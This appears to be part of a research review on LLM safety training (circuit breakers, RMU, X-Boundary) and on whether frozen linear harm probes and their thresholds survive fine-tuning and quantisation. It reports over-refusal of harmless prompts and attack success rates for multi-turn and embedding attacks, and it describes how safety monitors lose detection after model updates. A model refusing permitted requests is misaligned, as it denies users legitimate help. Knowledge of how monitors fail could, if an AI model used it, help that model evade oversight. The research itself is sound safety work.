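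A model can start refusing harmless requests without further training. Yousefpour and colleagues put a short safety instruction before each prompt, such as telling the model not to answer if its answer could hurt someone. Llama-3's compliance on WildJailbreak fell from 92.0% to 65.6%. Since the weights hadn't changed, the model can't have lost any knowledge or ability to tell the requests apart. A rise in refusals after RR is therefore poor evidence that RR has erased distinctions from the hidden states.

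### Boundary prompts among the hidden states

Lu and colleagues trace over-refusal to where boundary prompts lie in hidden-state space. One such prompt asks about the harmful effects of methamphetamine on the body, so it names the same drug as a request for a recipe. They plotted the hidden states of harmful and boundary examples after refusal training, DPO, RR and a method that lowers the probability of harmful answers. In each plot, some boundary examples lay among the harmful ones. X-Boundary separated the two groups much more clearly.

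X-Boundary keeps RR's two loss terms and adds a third:

$$\text{ReLU}\big(\cos(h'_{\text{refusal}},h_{\text{boundary}})\big)$$

Here $h'_{\text{refusal}}$ is the new hidden state for a refusal of a harmful request, and $h_{\text{boundary}}$ is the original hidden state for a boundary prompt with a helpful answer. The term is zero when the angle between the two is 90 degrees or more. Lu and colleagues use refusals because they expect most harmful hidden states to end up near those of refusals during training.

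Two-dimensional plots leave out most of the structure of a space with thousands of dimensions, so two groups can look mixed when they are not. A better test of the explanation is an experiment on Qwen2.5-7B in which Lu and colleagues added the parts of their method one at a time. In the table, ActorAttack is one of the multi-turn attacks, and the last three columns show refusal rates on harmless prompts.

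| Training | ActorAttack success | MMLU | OR-Bench | PHTest | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.0 | 74.3 | 1.7 | 5.6 | 6.0 |
| RR on single-turn data | 63.0 | 74.2 | 6.7 | 14.7 | 9.2 |
| Plus harmful conversations | 15.5 | 74.2 | 34.0 | 43.7 | 20.4 |
| Plus boundary prompts in the retain set | 15.5 | 74.2 | 6.3 | 25.0 | 18.0 |
| Plus the third loss term | 17.5 | 74.2 | 5.3 | 15.0 | 10.4 |

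MMLU stayed almost constant while refusals on PHTest varied from 5.6% to 43.7%. Most of the increase came with the harmful conversations, which also made the model resist ActorAttack. RR on single-turn data raised OR-Bench refusals by only five points here, so the jump of more than 30 points in Llama-3 doesn't happen with every model and dataset.

The fourth row shows how a benchmark can understate over-refusal when the retain set includes prompts from the same collection. Lu and colleagues added 500 boundary prompts from OR-Bench, all from outside its test set, to the retain set. Refusals on OR-Bench fell from 34.0% to 6.3%, but refusals on XSTest fell only from 20.4% to 18.0%. Lu and colleagues suggest that the added prompts helped less on XSTest because people wrote its prompts, while language models generated the training prompts.

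The third loss term used the same kind of examples but also reduced refusals on XSTest, to 10.4%. This supports the idea that the position of boundary prompts relative to harmful ones affects over-refusal. But the term acts on hidden states for refusals, so it may work mainly by making it harder for boundary prompts to trigger refusals, without making the model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Joad and colleagues found that strengthening a shared refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, which fits this second explanation well.

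Better separation slightly reduced safety. In the last step, ActorAttack's success rate rose by two points. Simply adding more boundary prompts to the retain set was worse. It reduced refusals but made attacks much more successful.

### Lost ability, misplaced refusal and broken generation

A model can fail a harmless question because it no longer knows how to answer, because it declines to answer, or because its answer falls apart. Over-refusal, as most researchers in this area use the term, covers both declining and falling apart. Simko and colleagues, for instance, label RepBend's garbled arithmetic "overrefused". Suppose a model refuses a share $r$ of the questions, breaks down on a share $b$ and is right on a share $a$ of the rest. Its score is then

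$$(1-r-b)\,a$$

A fall on GSM8K from 75.4% to 49.1% could mean that the model gives incoherent answers to 35% of the problems and answers the rest as accurately as before. It could also mean that every answer is coherent but more of them are wrong. Reporting $r$, $b$ and $a$ separately would distinguish the two cases.

For RepBend, the garbled examples and the much smaller drop on MMLU suggest that most of the loss comes from the model failing to generate coherent text. RR mainly makes the model refuse prompts it should answer, though some of its failures on boundary prompts may be gibberish that a grader counted as refusals. RMU's damage looks most like lost ability, since the model's scores fell on both multiple-choice and written tests while it could still write coherent solutions to arithmetic problems. The knowledge might still survive in a form that the later layers can't use.

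Researchers could distinguish refusal, faulty generation and lost ability by asking the same question in several ways. If a model declines to explain how to store bleach but continues correctly when given the first sentence of a good answer, it has kept the knowledge. If it garbles a written answer but picks the right one from a list, the problem is in generation. A model that fails in every format is more likely to have lost the ability.

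Broken generation can also distort safety scores. Simko and colleagues attacked the RR version of Llama-3 by altering the vectors that represent the prompt, and had two automatic judges rate the answers. The HarmBench judge counted the attack as successful for 90% of the harmful requests, and the StrongREJECT judge for only 29%. Simko and colleagues think the HarmBench judge relies too much on the opening words of an answer, which can sound helpful even if the rest is nonsense.

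Zou and colleagues propose using a probe to detect when RR has disrupted the hidden states, then stopping the answer and telling the user that the model has classified the request as harmful. Users would no longer see gibberish, but on a boundary prompt they would get a mistaken refusal instead and still have no answer.

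## Whether linear probes still work after safety training

Zou and colleagues propose replacing RR's gibberish with a clear message, which requires a probe that works on the RR model. Fitting a new probe is the safe choice, but many operators will already have one from the original model, with a threshold chosen to keep false alarms rare. Before reusing it, they would need to check whether the hidden states still contain the information that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, whether the old probe still scores the harmful ones higher, and whether the threshold still gives the same rate of false alarms. The same update can preserve some of these properties and not others.

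### Ranking and false alarms

Refitting the probe tests whether the hidden states still contain the information. The frozen probe's AUC is how often it scores a harmful prompt above a harmless one, and guessing gives 0.5. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that reach the alarm threshold. In the example below, an update adds 1.5 to every score while the threshold stays at 1.

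| | Harmless scores | Harmful scores | AUC | False alarms | Harmful caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | −3, −2, −1, 0 | −0.5, 1.5, 2, 3 | 0.94 | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| After | −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 | 1, 3, 3.5, 4.5 | 0.94 | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

The harmful prompt scores higher in 15 of the 16 pairs both times, because adding a constant doesn't change the order.

The effect is large when the threshold is strict. Suppose harmless scores follow a normal distribution and the operator sets the threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, so it flags 1% of harmless prompts. If an update raises every score by one standard deviation, the same threshold flags 9%. If the update also stretches the scores by 30%, it flags 15%. AUC stays the same in both cases, and a refitted probe would do as well as the old one did before the update.

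### Fine-tuning and quantisation

Duan measured how often an update spoils the ranking, using two open models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with probes for four properties at six layers. For each combination of model, property and layer, Duan fitted five probes on different samples of the training data and tested them on up to twelve updated versions of the model. This gave 2,520 test cells, each pairing one probe with one updated model. Some updates were adapter fine-tuning, and others were quantisation, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits so that it needs less memory to run.

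| Update | Cells | Median change in AUC | Fell by 0.05 or more | Ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit or 4-bit quantisation | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| GPTQ or AWQ quantisation | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantised weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

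Merging an adapter adds its product $BA$ to the original weights. This shouldn't change what the model computes, and nearly the same cells failed with and without merging. QLoRA trains an adapter on top of a model quantised to four bits, and Duan concludes that this combination is especially damaging. But every QLoRA cell used a safety adapter, while the LoRA rows average over adapters trained for general instructions, safety and privacy. Harmfulness probes degraded mainly after the safety-style updates, so the training data may explain part of the difference between QLoRA and LoRA.

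The results also depended heavily on what the probe was meant to detect. The table pools results from all twelve updates. Its fourth column gives the median change in the share of positive examples the probe caught at a 1% false-positive rate.

| Property | AUC before | Median change in AUC | Change in share caught | Fell by 0.05 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information in the text | 0.848 | −0.089 | −6.7 points | 57.1% |
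| Harmful request | 0.946 | −0.024 | −10.0 points | 35.9% |
| High-stakes situation | 0.983 | −0.014 | −11.7 points | 21.0% |
| Request the model should refuse | 0.993 | −0.005 | −3.3 points | 7.9% |

A third of these cells come from quantised models, which hardly changed, so the pooled rates understate the effect of fine-tuning. Duan's totals imply that at least 82% of the privacy cells lost 0.05 or more after fine-tuning, compared with at most 12% of the refusal cells. Duan trained and tested the refusal probe on XSTest, so its stability is an encouraging sign that it keeps working on boundary prompts. Duan suggests that privacy probes are fragile because they depend on fine details in low-variance directions, and because some of the adapters directly retrained how the model handles personal information.

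The high-stakes probes lost more detection at a 1% false-positive rate than the privacy probes, even though their AUC fell much less. These detection figures are coarse because each test set had at most about 150 negative examples, 1% of which is one or two prompts. Still, they show that detection at the strict thresholds operators use can fall a lot when AUC falls only a little.

In 42 cells where Duan fitted a fresh probe on the updated model, it recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC. An operator can also repair the old probe without labels by running the same prompts through both models, fitting a matrix $A$ that turns each new hidden state back into the old one, and computing the score as

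$$w\cdot(Ah')+b$$

Of the 216 cells in the grid, 111 needed repair. This realignment repaired all 111 by Duan's standard, which required only recovering half the lost AUC or raising it above 0.70. The actual recovery was much better, with privacy probes returning to an AUC of 0.853–0.861, against 0.855 originally. Maps fitted on mismatched pairs of prompts made the probes much worse, so the repair depended on a real correspondence between the two models. These results support the sceptic's claim that training can rearrange hidden states without destroying what they contain, at least for these properties and ordinary fine-tuning.

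Duan also tried to predict, before testing the probes, which ones would fail. A predictor using the model, property, layer, type of update and the old probe's accuracy ranked the AUC changes with a correlation of 0.68. Adding geometric measures, such as the distance between class averages and the ratio of between-class to within-class variance, raised the correlation only to 0.70.

### How a direction can turn without harming AUC

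Fine-tuning can also rotate the direction a probe relies on while leaving the probe able to rank prompts almost as well as before. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four base models using XSTest and applied them unchanged to two models derived from each: the developer's chat model and a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by training the base model on 800,000 examples prepared with its larger R1 model.

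For each model, Tsatsos computed a safety direction, the average hidden state for unsafe prompts minus the average for safe ones. Safety training rotated this direction by 17 to 34 degrees in the chat models and by 31 to 35 degrees in the reasoning models, but the AUC of the old probes changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

Both results can hold because a probe's score depends only on how far a hidden state lies along its weight vector $w$. Let $D$ be the gap between the average scores of safe and unsafe prompts, measured in standard deviations. If both sets of scores are normally distributed with the same spread, then

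$$\text{AUC}=\Phi\big(D/\sqrt2\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the safety direction turns by an angle $\theta$ away from $w$ and the spread of the scores stays the same, $D$ shrinks to $D\cos\theta$. Cosines fall slowly at first, so a turn of 35 degrees still leaves 82% of the gap.

The reasoning model made from Llama-3.1-8B had the largest rotation, 35.1 degrees. A probe trained on that model itself reached an AUC of 0.930, which corresponds to a gap of 2.09. Reducing the gap to 82% of its size gives a predicted AUC of 0.886 for the old probe, and Tsatsos measured 0.897. The old probe had scored 0.908 on the base model. The reasoning model separated the two kinds of prompt more clearly than the base model did, which made up for most of the loss from rotation.

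In all four reasoning models, the old probe kept between 88% and 98% of the gap, more than the angle predicted. Tsatsos suggests that part of the rotation was in directions perpendicular to $w$, where the probe can't detect it.

The angle of a rotation predicts probe failure poorly because the effect also depends on how much the hidden states vary along the other axis involved. Suppose harmful and harmless hidden states differ by 2 units along one axis, each class has a standard deviation of 1 along it, and the probe reads only that axis. Its AUC is 0.92. Rotating all the hidden states by 35 degrees toward a second axis, along which they previously did not vary, shrinks both the gap and the spread along the original axis by 18%, so AUC stays at 0.92. If the hidden states instead have a standard deviation of 10 along the second axis, unrelated to harmfulness, a rotation of only 10 degrees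 adds enough of that variation to the probe's scores to lower AUC to 0.76.

Even the 35-degree rotation that preserves AUC can make the original threshold too strict. If the rotation is centred on the average harmless state, a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless prompts before the rotation flags only 0.2% afterwards, and the share of harmful prompts it catches falls from 37% to 20%.

Tsatsos also built 38 comparison directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How". In the reasoning models, these directions rotated by similar amounts, so the rotation wasn't specific to safety.

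On boundary prompts from OR-Bench, which Tsatsos did not use for training, AUC again changed little, by −0.015 to +0.053. But at their default thresholds, the probes wrongly flagged 29–42% of these harmless prompts in the base models and 38–68% in the reasoning models. The probes also separated harmful from harmless prompts less well on OR-Bench, with AUCs of 0.67–0.84 in the base models. A simple classifier that used only the text reached 0.64, so the probes probably responded partly to alarming words instead of harmful intent.

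### When the threshold changes its meaning

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured the false-positive rate directly. They trained probes to detect harmful prompts and set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. They then replaced the model with a later public version, keeping the probes and thresholds fixed. The table shows four of their 18 tests.

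| Update | AUC | False alarms, after ÷ before | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B to its Instruct version | 0.917 → 0.911 | 17.4 | 40% → 79% |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B | 0.916 → 0.916 | 3.2 | 42% → 57% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.978 → 0.973 | 0.06 | 74% → 37% |
| Tülu 3, before and after DPO | 0.987 → 0.986 | 0.8 | 83% → 78% |

In the first row, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The table's ratio is slightly higher than these rates imply because Shire and Kim averaged the ratios over many random splits of the data.) AUC fell by 0.0058, the largest change in any of the 18 tests. In the third row, the probe missed nearly two thirds of harmful prompts after the update. Duan's AUC criteria would have flagged neither update.

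False alarms at least doubled in eight of the nine tests in Shire and Kim's first group, most of which compared a base model with its chat version. In the second group, which mostly compared successive chat models or stages of post-training, they doubled in two of nine tests and fell by more than half in one. The difference between the groups could come from the step from base to chat model or from the prompt format, since the first group used raw prompts and the second mostly used chat formatting.

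CKA was no help either. Between Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B it never fell below 0.993 at any layer, yet false alarms tripled.

Shire and Kim explain most of the changes by the average and spread of the harmless scores. With a threshold $T$, average $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ before the update, and $\mu'$ and $\sigma'$ after it, they estimate the change in false alarms as

$$\frac{1-\Phi\big((T-\mu')/\sigma'\big)}{1-\Phi\big((T-\mu)/\sigma\big)}$$

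An operator can compute this estimate from stored harmless prompts without new labels. Across 156 combinations of update and layer, it flagged 92% of the cases where false alarms had at least doubled or halved, and correctly left 90% of the others unflagged. A rule based on AUC flagged only 2% of the cases with such a change.

The false-positive rate is also simple to correct. When Shire and Kim chose a new threshold using 1,000 stored harmless prompts, the rate returned to within 2% of its target. The detection rate didn't always recover fully. For Mistral-7B it was 35%, compared with 40% before the update. Realignment of the kind Duan used preserved AUC but was less suitable for correcting the false-positive rate. In the first group of tests, it left the rate off target by a factor of more than 1.5 in all nine cases with one way of fitting the map, and in six with another.

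A new threshold chosen on ordinary prompts may still be wrong for boundary prompts. After Microsoft updated its small model Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, false alarms on ordinary harmless prompts rose by 17%, but the probe flagged XSTest's safe prompts, which resemble harmful ones, more than twice as often. An operator who checked only ordinary traffic would have missed this larger increase.

### Safety data at equal training length

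Public releases differ in many ways, so Shire and Kim also ran a controlled comparison. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B with LoRA on either Alpaca's general instructions or PKU-SafeRLHF's safety examples, for 25, 100 or 400 steps. RR's 150 steps fall within this range.

After 25 training steps on safety data, the false-positive rate was typically off its target by a factor of 10, averaged over layers, compared with 1.6 after 25 steps on general data. After 100 steps, the factors were 4.6 for safety data and 1.4 for general data. A second safety dataset gave similar results, but it is weaker evidence because some of its conversations contained prompts from the test set.

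A shift almost perpendicular to the probe's direction can have such a large effect because the shift itself is large. After 25 steps on safety data, the average harmless hidden state at layer 12 had moved by 51 units, where one unit is a coordinate's original standard deviation. The cosine between this shift and the probe's direction was only 0.041, but that still moved the average state 0.041 × 51 ≈ 2.1 units towards the harmful side. After general training, the shift was 29 units and the cosine −0.001, so the average state moved 0.04 units the other way. Shire and Kim think safety training may push harmless prompts towards the region the probe classifies as harmful, though they haven't shown why.

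This is the best evidence so far that training on safety data damages existing probes more than training on other data does. It comes from one model and one training run per collection, so another random seed could give different numbers. The damage was worst after the shortest run, so a developer can't assume that stopping early will protect a probe.

### Relative representations and autoencoders

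If hidden states rotate from one model to the next, a probe could instead use features that rotation doesn't change. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, describe each input by its angles to a fixed set of example texts, called anchors. For anchor $a_j$, the feature is

$$r_j(x)=\arccos\frac{h(x)\cdot h(a_j)}{\lVert h(x)\rVert\,\lVert h(a_j)\rVert}$$

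With 300 anchors, every model gives 300 features, whatever its width. In the main version of the method, $h$ is the hidden states from all layers joined into one vector, so layers don't have to be matched between models.

Bakker and Louizos trained probes on these features in one model and applied them to others, including models from different developers. On average, the transferred probes kept at least 85% of the amount by which AUC exceeded 0.5, the level expected by chance. AUC for detecting unsafe answers to prompts from the BeaverTails dataset fell from 0.949 within one model to 0.864 across models. On TruthfulQA, where the probe had to identify the correct answer, AUC fell from 0.891 to 0.731. Transfer could fail even when a probe trained on the new model could easily detect the property.

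Probes that use relative features also held up better after updates than ordinary probes. Shire and Kim report that ordinary probes on Qwen2.5 models in this study lost 5.1 to 9.7 points of AUC after fine-tuning on refusals, averaged over layers. Relative features stay the same when all the hidden states rotate or grow by the same factor, but, like the mean cosine, they change when a constant vector shifts all the states. Shire and Kim found this kind of shift, so an operator should still check the threshold after an update.

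Sparse autoencoders are another way to read hidden states. They express each state as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Tsatsos describes a 2024 test by Kissane and colleagues, who used a dictionary trained on base Mistral-7B to reconstruct the hidden states of its chat version. The reconstruction preserved 98.85% of the chat model's ability to predict text, compared with 99.01% for a dictionary trained on the chat model itself. The same approach worked poorly for Gemma 2B. A more recent study by Galichin and colleagues found that dictionaries from base models reconstructed chat models' hidden states 7–8% worse, and that the old features remained relevant but activated in different patterns. An alarm that relies on one such feature could therefore become unreliable even if the dictionary as a whole still fits well.

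### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement over AUC seems to come from the choice of layer. Shire and Kim chose the layer where the original probe worked best and found almost no loss there, though AUC fell by up to 0.106 at the worst layers. Tsatsos also chose layers by how well they separated the prompts, whereas Duan pooled six fixed layers and Bakker and Louizos averaged over layers. An operator who uses one well-chosen layer should expect results closer to those of Shire and Kim and of Tsatsos.

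Token position probably matters too. Duan read the last token of the chat-formatted prompt, while Shire and Kim averaged over many tokens. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared six base models with their post-trained versions, using probes for whether a person or an AI had written a German text. The base models' probes worked almost as well on the post-trained versions at the tokens of the text. At the position where the model gives its answer, post-training had reorganised the information and sometimes weakened it. Position also matters for methods like RR that target harmful answers. In a small check, Duan found that AUC fell by 0.082 for probes on the model's response and by 0.030 for probes on the prompt.

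Laubrock's study also shows why a working probe isn't evidence of intact ability. Probes could tell human from AI text well, but the models couldn't do this well in their own answers, and post-training made those answers less accurate on average. Post-training did improve the models' answers about whether negated statements were true. Probes could already read this information in the base models, and several models learned to use it during post-training.

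How well a probe holds up also depends on the kind of update. Quantisation hardly affected AUC in Duan's tests, and the later post-training stages that Shire and Kim examined changed false alarms by less than a quarter. Shire and Kim also describe an anonymous study in which most of the loss in probe performance appeared after supervised fine-tuning, before preference and reinforcement training. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos found that models trained from the base by reinforcement learning alone had almost the same hidden states as the base model, which left little change that could degrade a probe.

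Some differences between studies remain unexplained. XSTest probes were the most stable in Duan's study, but Bakker and Louizos found large losses with XSTest. Shire and Kim's own LoRA runs had a median AUC loss of about 0.009, a quarter of Duan's, and they don't know whether the model, data, property or amount of training explains the difference.

### Models trained with a loss on hidden states

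None of these studies tested RR, RMU, RepBend or the triplet loss. Zou and colleagues trained harmfulness probes as an alternative to RR. With thresholds set to match RR's refusal rate on ordinary requests, linear probes reduced the average success rate of five kinds of harmful prompt against Llama-3 from 32.6% to 9.0%, while RR reduced it to 3.1%. They suggested combining the two methods, but tested the probes only on models without RR. *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals* comes closer to testing probes after this kind of training. It describes safety training guided by a frozen probe, and harm was still linearly readable from the hidden states afterwards.

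Li and colleagues ran the most direct test by fitting new probes after unlearning with CUT. They trained each probe to pick the correct answer to four-option questions about biological weapons and cyberattacks, using half the questions for training and half for testing. Accuracy was only slightly above chance at every layer. They conclude that CUT removed the information instead of hiding it.

The result doesn't fully support that conclusion. CUT updates only three layers, so the hidden states before those layers are the same as in the original model, and low probe accuracy there can't be an effect of unlearning. The later layers are more informative, but a linear probe could miss knowledge that the model stores in another form. The test also concerns answers to specific questions, and a model could lose those answers but still clearly represent that a prompt is about biological weapons,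 which is what a safety monitor has to detect.

RMU should make that broader distinction very easy for a refitted probe, because it moves the hidden states of all harmful texts towards one point. The old probe's performance would depend on the random vector $u$ used in training. If training fully succeeds, every harmful text has the hidden state $cu$ and so gets the same score, $c\,w\cdot u+b$. AUC is then the share of harmless prompts that score below this value. If the value is one standard deviation above the harmless average, AUC is 0.84, but a threshold set for 1% false alarms catches no harmful prompts. With a different $u$, the shared score could be above the threshold, and the same probe would catch all of them.

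For RR, the retain term gives some protection against false alarms. A probe's score can change by no more than the length of its weight vector times the distance the hidden state moved:

$$\lvert w\cdot h'-w\cdot h\rvert\le\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert h'-h\rVert$$

Unlike ordinary fine-tuning, RR directly penalises moving the hidden states of harmless texts away from their original positions. False alarms should therefore stay near their old rate for prompts like those in the retain set, though not necessarily for other boundary prompts. The old probe is more likely to start missing harmful prompts, since nothing in RR's loss keeps their hidden states on the alarm side of the old boundary. These misses would matter less if the prompts produce only gibberish. An attack that gets past RR probably leaves the hidden states closer to their original positions, where the old probe is more likely to recognise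 them. But an operator who uses alarms to find and ban attackers would miss many failed attempts.

The triplet loss should also help refitted probes, because it moves harmful and harmless hidden states apart. But it protects old thresholds much less than RR does, because it lets harmless states move a long way without penalty. Its KL term protects only the model's output, and later layers can keep that output stable even when the hidden states have shifted enough for a frozen probe to misclassify them. In this respect the triplet loss resembles the ordinary safety fine-tuning that Shire and Kim tested, where a fixed threshold became unreliable within 25 steps.

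## An experiment that could decide between the views

Most of the evidence comes from separate studies of hidden states, abilities and probes, and few of these studies used models trained with a loss on hidden states. Measuring all three in the same models could settle more. Liu and colleagues come closest to this, but their safety stage was refusal training. A small laboratory could afford to apply similar controls to RMU, RR, RepBend and the triplet loss.

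### The models to train

The laboratory would start from two models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. In tests by Simko and colleagues, RepBend lowered Llama's GSM8K score by 26 points but did not lower Mistral's. If the laboratory used only one of them, it could mistake a quirk of that model for a general effect.

Every run should use the same texts, adapter size, number of steps and target layers. The published versions differ in several of these. RR's loss acts on layers 10 and 20 of Llama-3, for example, while Simko and colleagues collect harmful hidden states from layers 20 to 31. Comparing the released models therefore can't separate the effect of the loss from the effect of layer choice.

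| Trained model | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| One with each of the four losses | Mistaking a fault of one loss for a property of all of them |
| Retain term only | Blaming the push on harmful text for damage that any disturbance would leave |
| Next-token training on the retain set | Blaming safety training for what any fine-tuning of this length does |
| Each loss with harmful and harmless labels shuffled | Blaming harmful content for what a push on any texts does |
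| Refusal training, to equal safety | Blaming losses on hidden states for a cost of safety in general |

The retain-only run will do nothing if its adapter starts with $B$ at zero, as adapters do, because $h'$ then equals $h$ and the retain term is already at its minimum. The laboratory should instead start $B$ at random values, large enough to move harmless hidden states about as far as RR moves them early in training, and then train on the retain term to repair the damage. Any damage that remains after training is the effect of disturbing the model at all.

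Shuffling the labels applies each loss to a random selection of texts. Some of these are harmless, so this control will probably do more damage than real safety training, and a bad score from it is weak evidence by itself. A placebo topic would be a fairer comparison. The laboratory could treat gardening texts as the harmful set and then test for lost ability in botany. If botany scores fall as much as chemistry scores do after real safety training, the damage comes from moving the hidden states for any coherent topic.

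The methods should be compared at equal safety because a method can do little damage to a model's abilities simply by adding little safety. When Simko and colleagues attacked Llama-3 by altering the vectors that represent the prompt, 29% of attacks succeeded against RR, 39% against RepBend and 12% against the triplet model, as scored by the StrongREJECT judge. With only 41 requests, each rate has a standard error of 5 to 8 points. With 400 requests and a success rate near 10%, the standard error would be 1.5 points. Refusal training may never resist prefilling as well as RR does, so the laboratory should save every model at several points in training and compare damage at levels of safety that both methods reached.

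Each condition also needs several random seeds, because two runs of the same recipe give different models. Duan trained safety adapters with three seeds and found that the median change in a frozen probe's AUC varied by up to 0.024 between seeds. That is more than half the typical loss of 0.037 after LoRA training.

Testing the eleven conditions in the table with five seeds and two starting models requires 110 runs. The slowest version of the triplet method takes up to 12 hours on one processor, so the total is at most about 1,320 processor-hours. Simko and colleagues used roughly 2,000 for their whole study.

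### Texts and hidden states

The laboratory needs about 10,000 each of ordinary, boundary and harmful prompts, because smaller sets would understate the rank. It should keep whole collections out of training, not just individual prompts, because Lu and colleagues found that including OR-Bench boundary prompts in the retain set protected other OR-Bench prompts far better than it protected XSTest prompts.

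The laboratory should give every model the same prompts with the same fixed replies and record its hidden states at every layer. The fixed replies keep a model that produces gibberish from distorting the comparison. Repeating the measurements on the models' own answers would then show what happens in real use.

The geometric measures are effective rank, centred and raw anisotropy, and within-class variance for each kind of prompt, all defined earlier. The laboratory should also measure some concepts unrelated to safety, because without that comparison a low rank for safety could look like a side effect of safety training. *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (2026) found safety only 1.9 times as concentrated as concepts such as the difference between English and French in Gemma-2-9B, and 2.7 times in Llama-3.1-8B.

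### Abilities, new tasks and probes

The ability tests should require long answers in mathematics, code and tool use, with and without chat markers. For each answer, the laboratory should record whether the model refused, became incoherent or was simply wrong.

If a model reasons before it answers, the laboratory should also test it with the reasoning switched off. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful. The model's internal readings shifted steadily as that share grew. Until the share reached 90%, though, its answers stayed as well aligned as those of a model trained only on correct advice. With reasoning off, the answers shifted steadily too. Reasoning might hide lost ability in the same way, so the unchanged AIME scores that Lu and colleagues found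 in a reasoning model may not mean that it lost no ability.

Single answers can also miss a loss of variety. Li and colleagues collected $N=512$ answers to each problem and estimated the chance that at least one of $k$ tries would be right. If $c$ of the answers are correct, the estimate is

$$1-\binom{N-c}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k}$$

A problem that the model solves in 2 of 512 tries adds only 0.004 to its one-try score but 0.75 to its 256-try score. If safety training removed those two solutions, the one-try score would hardly change.

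To measure how easily the models can be trained later, the laboratory could teach each one two new tasks, sorting questions about poisons by substance and sorting contracts by type. Only the first task is close to the harmful set. Each model would be trained with 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000 examples, because using only a large number could hide slower learning. The laboratory should tune the learning rate separately for each condition. Otherwise, a model whose hidden-state vectors had only grown longer might seem harder to teach.

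The experiment would reuse some probes from the original model, with their thresholds unchanged, and refit others on each trained model. The probes should cover sentiment and truth as well as harmfulness, because damage to all three would suggest a general change in the hidden states. Liu and colleagues also train probes on shuffled labels, which is useful because a hidden state in Llama-3 has 4,096 coordinates. That is enough for a linear probe to separate almost any few hundred training examples perfectly, even with random labels, so only accuracy on new examples is informative.

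### How large a difference has to be

GSM8K has 1,319 problems. For a model that solves 75% of them, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{0.75\times0.25/1319}\approx1.2\text{ points}$$

The standard error of the difference between two such models, treated as independent, is $\sqrt2$ times that of a single model, or 1.7 points. A difference of less than about 3.3 points could therefore be due to chance.

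Comparing the models problem by problem is much more sensitive than comparing their total scores. Suppose the original solves 989 problems and the safety-trained model solves 956, a drop of 2.5 points. In an unpaired test, that drop is 1.5 standard errors, too few to rule out chance. Suppose also that the safety-trained model failed 83 problems that the original solved and solved 50 that the original failed. Both models got the same result on the other 1,186 problems, which add almost no noise. The standard error of the paired comparison is therefore only 0.87 points, and the same drop is 2.9 standard errors.

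The gain depends on how often the two models agree. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found that the paired standard error is usually close to the standard error of a single model. On GSM8K this would be 1.2 points, which corresponds to the two models getting different results on about 19% of the problems.

Some of the remaining noise comes from the choice of problems and some from randomness in the answers. Having each model answer each problem several times reduces only the noise from randomness. On MATH500, another mathematics test, Wang found that the standard error from the choice of problems was typically less than half the standard error from randomness. The table assumes exactly half for GSM8K.

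| Comparison on GSM8K | Standard error | Smallest significant difference | Difference found 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per problem | 1.7 | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Paired, one answer | 1.2 | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Paired, eight answers | 0.65 | 1.3 | 1.8 |

By these figures, the triplet model's 1.1-point drop on GSM8K could be chance even with eight answers per problem. Pairing and averaging help most on small tests. For HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, Wang gives a threshold of 11 points without pairing, 8 with pairing, and 2 to 4 with both pairing and averaging.

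Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of problems needed:

$$n=(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2\,\frac{\omega^2+\sigma_A^2/K_A+\sigma_B^2/K_B}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\delta$ is the difference to detect, and $\omega^2$ is the variance, across problems, of the gap between the two models' chances of success. $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of each model's repeated answers to one problem, and $K_A$ and $K_B$ are the numbers of answers per problem. The bracket is 2.8 for a 5% false-positive rate and an 80% chance of finding a real difference. Under the assumptions of the table, detecting a one-point drop with eight answers per problem takes about 4,400 problems. Even with unlimited answers, the experiment would need about 2,900 problems, so the laboratory would have to add other mathematics tests to GSM8K.

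Lowering the sampling temperature makes answers less random, but it is a poor substitute for averaging repeated answers. In Miller's example with true-or-false questions, lowering the temperature removes the randomness but leaves a variance three times the lowest that averaging could reach.

Related questions need a further correction. If 1,200 boundary prompts consist of 200 requests in six wordings each, and results for different wordings of the same request correlate at 0.5, they provide only as much information as about 340 independent prompts. Miller found that ignoring this kind of grouping made the standard error on one reading test a third of its correct size.

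These formulas don't account for variation between training runs. A new seed changes a model's answers to many problems together, so adding problems doesn't average out this variation. If runs of the same recipe differ with a standard deviation of one point, two recipes must differ by about 2.3 points to be distinguishable with three runs each, or about 1.5 points with five runs each. An analysis that treats both problems and seeds as random samples would account for both kinds of noise.

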